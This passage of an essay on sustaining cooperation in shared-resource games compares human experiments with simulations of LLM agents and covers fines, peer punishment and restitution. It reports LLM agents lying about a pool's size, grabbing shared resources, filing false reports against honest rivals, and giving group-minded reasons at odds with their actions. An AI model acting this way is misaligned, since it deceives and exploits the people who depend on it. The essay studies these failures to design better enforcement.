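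In a made-up example of one way this can happen, two players, Ann and Ben, split 100 points and share whatever the public good produces. Ann's contributions are multiplied by 1.8 and Ben's by 1.2.

| Ann's endowment | Ben's endowment | Each earns if both contribute everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 25 | 82.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 25 | 75 | 67.5 |

In the last row, Ben has 75 points if nobody contributes and 67.5 if everybody does. Ann cannot threaten him with the end of cooperation, because he would prefer that. Hauser and colleagues start from the same idea, that people can sustain cooperation through reciprocity only if they are equal enough for everyone to face similar consequences.

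Inequality is not always harmful, since both players do better in the first row than under an equal split. But a badly allocated endowment can make an ordinary selfish member impossible for the others to influence. Anyone setting quotas or budgets should first check that each member would still lose something if cooperation ended.

### Twelve rounds with language models

Borah's simulation, SovSim, repeats the common version of the game for up to 12 rounds, using the pool of 120 units and the doubling rule from the previous section. Each group consists of four copies of the same model. Their instructions contain the rules and the payoff formula, with no encouragement to be greedy or generous. In addition to the conditions with equals, a boss and a king, Borah added a fourth in which the king tells the peasants how large the pool is and may lie about it.

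Eleven models played each condition five times. The table shows how many runs lasted all 12 rounds. It lists the six models in the main test separately because most of the detailed analysis covers only those six.

| Condition | Six main models (30 runs) | Five further models (25 runs) | All eleven (55 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four equals | 27 | 25 | 52 |
| Capped boss | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Uncapped king | 7 | 8 | 15 |
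| Uncapped king who announces the pool's size | 4 | 3 | 7 |

For the six main models, the pool lasted 11.5 rounds on average among equals, 8.2 with a boss, 4.5 with a king and 3.8 with a king who makes announcements. Across all eleven, the averages are 11.7, 9.5, 5.0 and 3.7. (These figures count the round of collapse, so a score of 1 means that the agents emptied the pool immediately.)

The 55 runs per condition are weaker evidence than they appear, because Borah set the models to give their most likely answer every time, and several produced identical results in all five runs. The paper's very small p-values are calculated as if each run were a separate observation. Counting models is safer, and the pool still lasted for fewer rounds with an uncapped king than among equals in nine of the eleven models. Only GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool going in all five runs with a king. With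 more randomness in the answers, GPT-4o's pool collapsed in one run in five, and GPT-4o-mini's still collapsed in every run.

Borah tested whether the models were just playing a king as stories portray one by renaming the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A", keeping the rules the same. GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool in about one round, with its last mover taking 98 percent of what the others had left, against 96 percent with the old labels. GPT-4o still lasted all 12 rounds. The test is limited, though, because GPT-4o-mini always fails and GPT-4o always succeeds, which leaves little room for a label to make a difference. GPT-5 or o3, which fall in between, would have made a better test.

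Borah also compared the models with the human kings of the original experiment, but that comparison needs correcting. The paper reports that human peasants left $13.41 in the pool, which is impossible because three peasants who can take at most $30 each always leave at least $30 of the $120. In the original experiment, $13.41 is what each peasant left of her $30 share, so about $70 remained for the king. Similarly, the $18.16 figure for human kings is what they took beyond a full $30 share, so they took about $48 in all.

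Borah compared that $18.16 with the 17.40 units that GPT-4o's kings took in total in the first round, and concluded that GPT-4o behaved most like people. But on a common scale, the human kings took nearly three times as much as GPT-4o's, and the closest model is Llama-3.3-70B, whose kings took 60. Even this comparison isn't fair, because the models had eleven more rounds to protect after the first and the human kings had none.

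### Seizing the pool makes the king poorer

Suppose the three peasants take 15 units each from a full pool, which leaves 75. A king who takes all 75 earns 25 points, and the game is over. A king who takes 15 earns 5 points for those and another 15 as his quarter of the 60 units left. The pool then refills, so he can earn the same 20 points again. **Seizing everything at once is worth 25 points, and twelve rounds of restraint are worth 240.**

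A king who cared only about his own score would therefore hold back, at least until the last round. He would seize the pool before then only if he valued a point in the next round at less than a fifth of a point in this one.

GPT-4o-mini took it anyway. In one run, its king had 78 units available, calculated that taking 72 would earn 25.5 points, and reasoned that this left "a reasonable amount in the pool for regeneration". It left 6 units, and the pool collapses below 12. The king calculated that round's payoff correctly but never calculated the next round's.

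GPT-4o-mini could do such calculations when Borah asked for them separately, choosing a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions. All six main models scored between 92 and 96 percent on questions that asked them to choose between a quick gain and a better long-term plan. The agents' stated intentions were also a poor guide to what they did. Two people read samples of the agents' reasoning and classed 57 percent of the samples from Llama-3.3-70B's kings as concerned with the group, although these kings took 60 of the 75 units available in the first round.

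These kings would already earn almost ten times as much by showing restraint, and they don't respond to that incentive, so they aren't selfish in the sense used here. A larger reward in later rounds might not help, because an agent that considers only the present round won't respond to it. A penalty in the same round might still work.

Other groups failed because of their peasants. In runs with o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, peasants argued that the king would take whatever they left, so they might as well take the maximum of 30 themselves. One o4-mini peasant supported this with backward induction, reasoning that everyone will grab in the last round, so everyone should grab in the round before, and so on back to the first.

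That argument works when the rounds are independent, but here there is nothing to take in round 12 unless the pool survives round 11. Even a king who expects a free-for-all in round 12 does better by waiting. Suppose 75 units are available to him in round 11. If he takes all 75, he earns 25 points. If he takes 15, he earns 20 points in that round, the pool refills, the peasants take 90, and he earns another 10 points from the last 30 units, for a total of 30 points.

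A last mover can also save the pool, since he sees how much the others have taken. Gemini-3.1-Flash's peasants exceeded an equal share in every round, but its king did so in only one round out of twelve, and all five pools lasted to the end. This is the offset condition from the previous section with the roles reversed, because the most powerful agent takes less to make up for the others.

### The last round

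GPT-4o's kings took modest amounts for eleven rounds, then about 75 units in the twelfth. In round 11 a king wrote about keeping the pool healthy, and in round 12 it wrote that sustainability no longer mattered because it was the final month. According to Borah, every last-round explanation by kings and peasants in these runs refers to the absence of a future.

When the peasants have taken 15 each, the last-round grab earns the king 5 extra points, and each peasant loses 15. Restraint was also the profitable choice in every earlier round, so eleven rounds of it are weak evidence that GPT-4o's kings cared about the peasants. The last round was the only one in which profit and concern for the peasants favored different choices, and the kings took most or all of what was left.

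This round is also the best match for the human game, in which there was never any future to protect. Human kings drew about $48 of the $70 available. People therefore look more restrained than GPT-4o in this comparison, although they look less restrained when compared with its first-round figures.

With three of the models, equals also seem to have emptied the pool at the end, as kings did. Their groups scored exactly 920 points in every run. That is the total from eleven rounds of taking 15 each, which earn a group 880 points, and one round of taking 30 each, which earns 40 and empties the pool. The same three models exceeded an equal share in exactly one decision out of twelve. The runs still counted as successes because the pool had lasted 12 rounds.

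### A king who controls the information

When the king could announce the size of the pool, the six main models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and four of them did so every time. Five of the six mostly understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less. GPT-4o-mini overstated it, once announcing 150 units when the pool can never hold more than 120.

These numbers are less alarming than they seem because the instructions told the king that the announcement did not need to match the true value, and warned the peasants that it might be false. The experiment therefore measures how often a model lies when the rules allow it, which may differ from how often it lies unprompted.

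For the six main models, lying changed who got the pool more than how long it lasted. The pool's average life fell from 4.5 to 3.8 rounds, which could be chance (p = 0.34), but the king's share of what the peasants left in the pool rose from 56 to 65 percent, and payoffs became significantly less equal. A false announcement can also protect the stock if the king means well. One of o3's kings announced 80 units instead of 120 and then took nothing. Results for the five further models suggest greater damage, but only because of Gemini-3.1-Flash. Its pool lasted all 12 rounds in all five runs under an ordinary king, but only 3 rounds when the king could make announcements.

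Recognising the king's lies did not save the peasants either. In a separate test, o4-mini identified false announcements every time, but the peasants had no power to stop the king, and its pools still collapsed almost at once.

### What a cap does

The comparison between bosses and kings is the closest SovSim comes to a test of caps, since both move last with full information and only the boss is limited to 30 units. For the six main models, the pool lasted 8.23 rounds with the cap and 4.53 without it. In Borah's 30 matched pairs of runs, the capped run lasted longer in 22, equally long in 7 and less long in 1. Nine of all eleven models did better on average with the cap, while GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash lasted 12 rounds either way.

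For some models the reason is obvious. In the first round, GPT-4o-mini's kings took 72.6 units on average and Llama-3.3-70B's took 60, and a cap of 30 would have ruled out both amounts. But GPT-5's kings took only 25.8 on average and o4-mini's 28.8, so the cap would have made little difference to their average take. Their pools still lasted 8.2 and 3.6 rounds longer under a boss.

The cap appears to have influenced the other three agents. GPT-5's bosses took about 30 in each round, more than its kings took at the start. Its workers took about 9 each, which brings the total to 57 and lets the pool refill completely. Its peasants, who faced a king, took an average of 15.6 each in the first round. Workers who know that the boss can take at most 30 can leave that much in the pool, but no amount is sure to be enough for a king who may take everything. A cap can therefore help even when the capped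 agent never reaches it, if the others know about it and believe it.

This explanation is hard to test because every group consists of copies of one model. Changing the king's powers also changes what the peasants expect, and both sides reason in the same way. Borah notes that the pool collapsed sooner where the leader took a larger fraction of what the others had left, and concludes that the most powerful agent largely decides the outcome. That fraction also rises when the others leave less. Kings played by o4-mini took 90 percent of the remainder on average, but in the first round their peasants had typically already taken 81 of the 120 units. Using one model for the king and another for the peasants would show which side was responsible.

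The cap was also too loose to protect the pool by itself. Four agents can empty the pool in one round by taking 30 units each, and 19 of the 55 runs with a boss ended in collapse. **Caps guarantee that a stock survives only if their total is no more than its regrowth**, which here means 15 units per agent when the pool is full. If something else shrinks the pool, the caps have to shrink too, as with the fixed quota in the fishery example.

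Borah calls the boss's cap "analogous to a graduated sanction", one of Ostrom's design principles. The comparison doesn't hold, because such a sanction follows a violation and a boss cannot choose an amount above 30. A boss also earns points by the same formula as a king. Borah also writes that the cap alters "only the set of actions available", which fits a hard limit. Such a limit would also stop an unresponsive agent.

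SovSim has no real sanctions to compare with the cap. The peasants can't talk to the king, punish him or remove him, so they can respond to a greedy king only by changing how much they take. With 75 units available, the king earns 21.25 points for the round if he stops at 30 and 25 if he takes everything. A fine of 4 points for going over 30 would therefore be enough to stop a king who thinks only about the current round, if someone could impose it and he took it into account.

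## Fines and peer punishment

A fine can stop the king only if somebody imposes it and he treats it as a loss. We can use the economic theory of crime to work out how large the fine has to be, and experiments to learn who is willing to impose one, on whom, and at whose expense.

### How large a fine has to be

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats an offender as someone who compares a safe income with a gamble. In the last round of the king's game, taking all 75 remaining units instead of 15 raises the king's score from 20 points to 25. If he gets caught with probability p and then pays a fine F, taking everything earns him 25 − pF on average, so restraint earns him more if pF exceeds 5. More generally, **a fine deters a selfish agent if the chance of detection times the fine exceeds the gain from the breach**.

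| Chance of getting caught | The fine must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 5 points |
| 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 10% | 50 points |

The calculation assumes that the king cares only about his average earnings. If he dislikes risk, a smaller fine is enough to deter him, and if he enjoys gambling, the fine must be larger. As with the two herders, fining the innocent by mistake weakens the deterrent.

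The fine needed to deter the king depends on how much he gains, not on how much damage he does. The three peasants lose 45 points in total when he empties the pool, but a fine of 6 prevents this if he is certain to receive it.

A flat fine, though, gives the king no reason to leave any units once he has decided to take more than 15. A charge on each extra unit gives him one. He earns a third of a point by taking a unit and a quarter of a point by leaving it, so taking it gains him only a twelfth of a point. If he is sure to lose more than that on every unit above 15, he has no reason to take the sixteenth, however much the peasants have left him.

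Becker also pointed out that detection costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. In theory, the cheapest policy is therefore to employ very few inspectors and set enormous fines.

### Where fines fail

That policy works poorly when breaches are very hard to see. If the harbour master spots one illegal catch in a hundred, the fine has to be more than a hundred times the gain to deter the offence. The offender may also control the evidence, as the king does when he announces the size of the pool.

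Enormous fines also work only if offenders can pay them. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take too little care, because a court can't take more than they have. On the lake, the fine had to be worth more than 40 tonnes when the others caught only half of all violations. Suppose everything the fourth owner has is worth 30 tonnes. Her expected loss is at most 15 tonnes, less than the 20 she gains, so she keeps overfishing. A larger fine won't help, so the other owners have to raise the detection rate above two-thirds to deter her.

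The same limit applies to the king. If the group can take only what he earned in the final round, his fine cannot exceed 25 points, and the chance of catching him must be above 20 percent to deter him. If it can also take the 220 points he saved over eleven restrained rounds, a chance of just over 2 percent is enough. An LLM agent usually owns nothing, so a fine either lowers a number in its prompt or charges the company that runs it. Fining the company changes the agent's conduct only if the company then changes the agent.

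No combination of p and F works on an unresponsive agent. An experiment in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) illustrates this. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that refusing earned the second player 40 points. An agent that follows its payoffs should then refuse any offer below 40.

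Only one of twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) set its cutoff there, and it was the only one trained to reason. Two others moved part of the way towards that cutoff, and two moved in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40. If losing 30 points doesn't change a model's choice, a fine of 30 points probably won't either. These were small models, and the Qwen3 models ran with their optional reasoning mode switched off, so the result is only weak evidence of how the strongest agents of 2026 would behave.

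### What people do when they can punish

Group members can fine one another without an authority. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports experiments in which groups of eight drew on a shared resource for money and, in some versions, could pay a fee to fine one another. In the version with the larger endowments, groups that could neither talk nor fine earned 21 percent of the maximum. Groups that could fine but not talk earned 37 percent, but only 9 percent after subtracting the fees and fines. People fined too much, and some fined in revenge.

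Groups earned more when they could talk. Those that could talk repeatedly, without any sanctions, earned more than 70 percent. Those that talked once and then chose to adopt fines earned 93 percent, or 90 percent after subtracting the cost of punishing. They rarely had to use the fines, because almost everyone kept the agreement. Only a few groups played each version. The groups with fines had also chosen them, so some of the gain may come from the kind of group that makes this choice.

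Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) found a larger benefit in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. Each player in a group of four received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member. After seeing the contributions, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. When the groups changed every round, players contributed an average of 19 percent of their tokens without punishment and 58 percent with it. When the groups stayed the same, more than four-fifths of players contributed everything in the final round with punishment, whereas contributions without it fell most of the way to zero.

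Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) then asked whether people would choose to live under such a rule. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, 84 subjects played 30 rounds and chose before each one between a group with sanctions and a group without. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. By the end 93 percent did, and they contributed nearly everything they could. Free riders could move to the other group before any round, but contributions there had fallen to nothing.

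People sometimes punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. Players could spend one token to remove three from another player. In some cities, many subjects punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, often apparently in revenge for earlier punishment. This was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. Average contributions with punishment ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to about 18 in Boston.

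This affects the inequality above. If contributors are as likely to lose money as free riders, contributing no longer protects anyone from that loss, and a larger fine only makes everyone poorer.

### Who pays for the punishment

If one member of Fehr and Gächter's group contributes nothing, she keeps 20 tokens and gives up the 8 she would have got back by contributing them, a gain of 12. If each token spent on punishment removes three of hers, as in Herrmann's version, another member has to spend 5 tokens to leave her worse off than if she had contributed. If she then contributes 20 in the next round, each of the others receives 8. The member who punished her is 3 tokens better off overall, while the two who did not are 8 better off.

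So everyone prefers to leave the punishing to others, and economists call those who do so second-order free riders. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models this problem through payoffs. Punishers contribute like ordinary cooperators but also pay a cost for each defector they fine. An ordinary cooperator therefore earns more than a punisher in the same group whenever there is a defector to fine. If people copy whoever earns most, punishers die out first, and then nothing deters the defectors.

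A selfish member gains nothing from punishing in the last round, since the offender has no later round in which to improve. The same is true in groups whose members change every round. Yet Fehr and Gächter's subjects punished in both situations, so many of them must have wanted something besides money.

Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion supplies a motive, which is that people dislike being behind a free rider. It also gives a condition for when this is enough. Let m be the number of willing punishers in a group of n, and c what it costs one of them to remove 1 dollar from somebody else. The remaining members are selfish. Full contributions by everyone can be an equilibrium if the punishers satisfy a + β ≥ 1, which makes them willing to contribute when others do, and

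c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (m − 1)(α + β)]

In this equilibrium, the punishers split the punishment so that the offender ends up with exactly as much as each of them. If he contributed d dollars less than the others, each punisher removes d/(m − c) from his payoff. A punisher who does less than her part saves money, but she ends up with less than the offender and more than the other punishers. The condition is met when her dislike of these two inequalities outweighs the saving.

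The three conditional cooperators from the earlier example (α = 1, β = 0.6 and a = 0.5) stopped contributing because of one selfish player. The table shows what would change if they could punish.

| Willing punishers in a group of four | Each dollar spent must remove more than |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | $6.00 |
| 2 | $4.40 |
| 3 | $2.80 |

With the usual rate of three to one, three punishers are enough and two are not. Suppose all three contribute their 10 dollars and the selfish player keeps his. He has 25 dollars and they have 15. Each spends $1.25 to remove $3.75 from him, and all four end up with $13.75. He would have had $20 by contributing, so he contributes, and nobody has to punish. **The same three people whose cooperation one free rider destroyed can now sustain it.**

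If one of the three leaves the punishing to the other two, her utility falls only slightly, from 13.75 to 13.67. It is also still an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, so the condition shows that cooperation is possible but not that it will happen.

An unresponsive player would keep his 10 dollars every round regardless of punishment. Each time, the other three would spend a total of $3.75 to remove $11.25 from him.

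### Appointing an enforcer

Groups can avoid some of this by making punishment one member's job. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018) studies how to give that member, the enforcer, a reason to punish. In its simplest model, producers choose each period how much effort to put into helping one another. The enforcer doesn't produce anything, but he benefits from their effort. He can pay to hurt a producer who shirks, but he would rather keep the money if he considered only the current period.

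The enforcer punishes shirkers because all the producers will stop cooperating if he fails to. Suppose three producers together give him 6 points a round, and he values each round at nine-tenths of the one before. Their future cooperation is worth 54 points to him, so he will give up as many as 54 points to punish a shirker and keep the producers cooperating.

The enforcer will punish less harshly if the producers also suspend cooperation after each breach. If they suspend it for five rounds, his future with them is worth only 32 points, and he will give up no more than that to punish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when the enforcer's punishments are effective enough, the best arrangement under full information is for him to punish an offender once, as harshly as he is willing to, and for everyone then to return to cooperating. When his punishments are less effective, the group does better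 by adding a penalty of its own, such as requiring the offender to contribute extra for one period.

Mistakes also do less damage under this arrangement. If the only penalty for a breach is that the group stops cooperating, a single mistake by one producer can trigger it. With an enforcer, cooperation breaks down only if a producer makes a mistake and the enforcer then makes one too.

The enforcer is still an ordinary selfish agent, and the scheme depends on his wanting cooperation to continue, because otherwise he would have no reason to punish anyone. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also set aside the danger that an enforcer appointed to control a group's king could become a second king and use his power to rob the producers.

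When LLM agents design rules themselves, they seem to prefer centrally administered penalties to peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed which rules to adopt in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties, all to be administered by an overseer or the simulation. They never proposed that an agent spend its own resources to punish another, although an automated search for good rules did produce such a rule.

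### LLM agents choose a group

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave LLM agents the choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people, between a group with sanctions and a group without. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Agents in the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

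With all seven agents in one group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only 4.6, so it would gain 15.4 by keeping them. The other six could have made free riding unprofitable by spending one punishment token each, which would have taken 18 tokens from the free rider.

| Players | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
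| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% at the end | near 0% at the end | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
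| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All five contributed less than the four conventional models. The word "free-riders" in the paper's subtitle fits o1-mini and o1-preview well, but not o3-mini at low or medium effort, which mostly contributed around 10 tokens whatever happened.

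Unlike people, the conventional models cooperated without punishing much. Llama-3.3-70B gave about one punishment for every 16 rewards. When the researchers cut the damage from a punishment token from 3 to 1, Llama still contributed 94 percent of its tokens. That was a single run, but it suggests that the threat of punishment wasn't what kept Llama contributing.

Punishment also reduced what the agents earned. An agent that contributes c tokens on average should earn 40 + 0.6c if nobody punishes. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, but each punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the sender and 3 from the target. GPT-4o earned almost exactly what the formula predicts. GPT-4o-mini contributed slightly more but earned almost 7 tokens less per round. The agents in the high-effort o3-mini run should have earned 47.5 tokens but got 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody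 had contributed or punished. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner saw the same waste in groups that could fine but not talk.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues looked for the cause of free riding in the agents' explanations of their contributions. Of o1-mini's explanations, 28 percent were about profiting from the others' contributions, compared with 0.1 percent for the cooperative models. Cooperation came up in 28 percent of o1-mini's explanations and 92 percent of the cooperative models'. o1-mini usually avoided the sanctioning group, and the reasons it gave were risk and complexity. In the group without sanctions, its reasoning included the statement that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

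That is correct for a single round in a group without sanctions, but o1-mini missed that seven agents who all join the sanctioning group and contribute can earn 52 tokens each. The human subjects learned this by watching the sanctioning group prosper, whereas the seven copies of o1-mini had little such success to observe.

However, an agent's explanation may not describe what caused its behavior, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of how OpenAI trained a few models in 2024 and early 2025.

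Newer reasoning models look less like habitual free riders. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with exploitative ones. The experiment did not include fines, but the models responded strongly to how their partners behaved.

### Does punishment work on LLM agents?

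Peer punishment mostly didn't work in two tests from 2026. Bin Tareaf had groups of four play the standard public goods game, with and without the option to spend 1 point to remove 3 from another player. The option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

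Human contributions decline over ten rounds without punishment, and punishment stops the decline. Part of the explanation is that only one of Bin Tareaf's eleven models reduced its contributions when there was no punishment. Several ended the game contributing almost everything, so punishment could do little except make things worse.

That doesn't explain the results in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), where the models had room to contribute more. Without punishment, six sizes of Qwen 2.5 ended the game contributing between 8 and 16 tokens out of 20. With punishment, every size contributed 0.3 to 2.3 tokens less. In the human data Teo used for comparison, punishment raised the final contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

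Teo's models often punished the wrong agents. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly tended to punish low contributors. This looks like the pattern Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities, but revenge can't explain it here. At two of those three sizes, the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had received a punishment, and agents that had just been punished didn't hit back noticeably more at any size. Renaming the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" didn't consistently help. Teo warns that his program recorded unreadable replies as zero punishment, and that the targeting results were unstable.

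A larger model gave the opposite result. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams by rewarding the whole team for its joint result. During training, its contributions in a public goods game without punishment fell from 81 to 31 percent. With punishment, they stayed between 94 and 97 percent. This is the developers' own test of one model, but it most resembles the human case, since contributions declined only when punishment was unavailable.

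These results fit the deterrence condition reasonably well. Punishment can raise contributions if there is free riding to deter, if it falls on the free riders, and if they respond to losses. Bin Tareaf's models often failed the first requirement and Teo's the second. Anyone who wants to use fines among LLM agents should test all three requirements on the models they plan to use, because the human results don't necessarily apply to them.

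### False accusations

Bad agents can also use punishment against honest ones. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let LLM agents report one another for breaking the rules in three simulated settings: product marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and a fishery. In the first version, any report removed its target from the game. Half the agents ran on a model with extra training on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting. In the marketing and chatbot settings, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, and honest agents were removed almost as fast as dishonest ones.

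In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that a marketer benefits from removing any competitor, whereas a fisher gains most from stopping those who overfish. A shared stock can therefore give even a badly behaved member a reason to report honestly. But agents whose prompts simply told them to win at all costs filed false reports there too, and the fishery collapsed within three rounds because most of the fishers had been removed.

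Having a small language model check each report helped in almost every setting, but an agent could still file false reports at no cost to itself. Ye and Steinhardt's most reliable version gives each agent a credibility score:

credibility = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker has upheld, f is the number it has rejected, and k sets how heavily false reports count. Every agent starts with a credibility of two-thirds, and the checker looks at an accused agent only when the credibility of the reports against it adds up to at least that much. With k = 3, one false report cuts an agent's credibility to one-third, and it needs six upheld reports to get back to two-thirds. After a second false report, it needs 18 in all. An agent therefore can't keep its influence by mixing honest reports with false ones.

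This version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. A harsher version removed any agent whose report the checker rejected. It did best when the bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse the system. But among the chatbots with the retrained model, it did worse than removing agents at random, because honest agents also file mistaken reports and the checker makes mistakes too.

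## Taking back the gains and expelling the offender

A fine leaves the fish in the offender's boat, so it protects the lake only if it changes what she does next. The others could instead put the fish back or keep her off the lake, and neither remedy depends on her caring about losing anything.

Restitution means returning to the shared stock what somebody wrongly took from it, and it is a rather weak deterrent. Suppose an outsider can take 55 tonnes when the limit is 10, and the group seizes the whole catch whenever it notices. She gets 10 tonnes for certain if she keeps the rule, and 55 if she breaks it and escapes notice. A selfish outsider therefore breaks the rule unless the group catches her more than about 82 percent of the time. If the group takes back only the 45 tonnes above the limit, she can't lose by trying. The same problem arises in law. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research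 group, says the standard case for punitive damages is that making wrongdoers pay only for the harm they cause deters too little.

But restitution puts the fish back every time the group catches her, whether or not it deters her.

This matters for AI agents because many are stateless, meaning they keep no memory between sessions. An agent can't learn from a penalty it doesn't remember. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed protocol for knowledge bases that many AI agents edit, therefore designs its sanctions to contain damage and alert the agent's operator as well as to deter, and it backs them with technical enforcement. One sanction, quarantine, reduces an agent's voting weight and sends its contributions to a low-priority review queue. Quarantine doesn't count towards heavier sanctions, so an agent can return to full participation once its operator has repaired it.

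### One greedy outsider

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests restitution on LLM agents that share a fishery. With a single adversarial agent, such as a greedy outsider, the stock fell to zero within two to three rounds despite social pressure. The researchers then added a formal rule under which a majority vote immediately returned the sanctioned agent's catch to the pool. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight random seeds (p < 0.015). Expelling the outsider or delaying the return worked less well.

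The abstract gives the improvement as a ratio without naming the measure. If the measure is survival time, a fishery that lasted 2 or 3 rounds without the rule lasted between 5 and 13 with it. At the lower end of that range, the rule would have only delayed the collapse.

Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. The researchers conclude from this contrast that formal enforcement works because it doesn't depend on the outsider responding to social pressure. This is plausible and fits the earlier GovSim runs, where the greedy newcomer cut back after the villagers talked to it. A more direct test would replace the outsider with a simple script that takes as much as it can, regardless of what anyone writes or how they vote. Immediate restitution would protect the stock from the script too, according to the arithmetic below.

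### Why the timing matters

In the version of GovSim used in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the simulation removes all the catches at once, so nobody can step in while the outsider is fishing. The first chance to undo the damage comes after the harvest, before the remaining fish double.

Suppose a lake holds its full stock of 100 tonnes, four agents take 10 tonnes each, and the outsider takes 55. Five tonnes remain, just enough to keep the stock alive.

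- If the group returns the 55 tonnes before the fish breed, the lake holds 60. That is more than enough to refill it to 100.
- If the group returns them after the fish have bred, the 5 tonnes have become 10, and the total is 65.
- If the group expels the outsider and lets it keep its catch, the lake holds 10. The other four must then stop fishing for four rounds while the stock grows to 20, 40, 80 and finally 100.

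More generally, let S be the stock before fishing, O what the others take and M what the outsider takes. Ignoring the upper limit, the stock at the start of the next round is

2(S − O) if the catch goes back before the fish breed, and

2(S − O − M) + M = 2(S − O) − M if it goes back afterwards.

Returning the fish late loses M tonnes, the offspring the seized fish would have had. M does not appear in the first formula, so **the size of the breach no longer matters if the group undoes it before the stock regrows**. When the others could respond only by fishing less, they could save the pool only if the rule-breaker's maximum take was no larger than the regrowth. With prompt restitution, they only have to keep their own catch to half the stock or less.

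The table shows the stock at the start of the next round for different breaches. The other four take 10 tonnes each in every row.

| Outsider's catch | Group returns it before regrowth | Group returns it after regrowth | Group expels the outsider, who keeps the catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 30 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| 40 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 55 | 100 | 65 | 10 |
| 60 | 100 | Fishery already dead | Fishery already dead |

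Any of the three remedies can cope with a breach of 20 tonnes. Against one of 60, only immediate restitution helps.

Late restitution also fails if the outsider keeps trying. After the first round the lake holds 65 tonnes. In the second, the others take 40 and the outsider takes the remaining 25, so no fish are left to breed, even though the group convicts the right agent and seizes its entire catch in both rounds. With prompt restitution, the same outsider can take 55 tonnes every round and the lake still refills each time.

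The group doesn't have to recover all the fish. The lake refills if 50 tonnes remain, so returning 45 of the 55 tonnes is enough. The group can therefore let the outsider keep 10 tonnes, which is an ordinary share.

Restitution has to work every time, though. If the group misses one vote, the lake's stock drops to 10 tonnes. On this arithmetic, the best response is to return the catch to restore the stock and expel the outsider in the same round to prevent another attempt. Expulsion alone does worse because the outsider leaves with the fish.

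### The threat of expulsion

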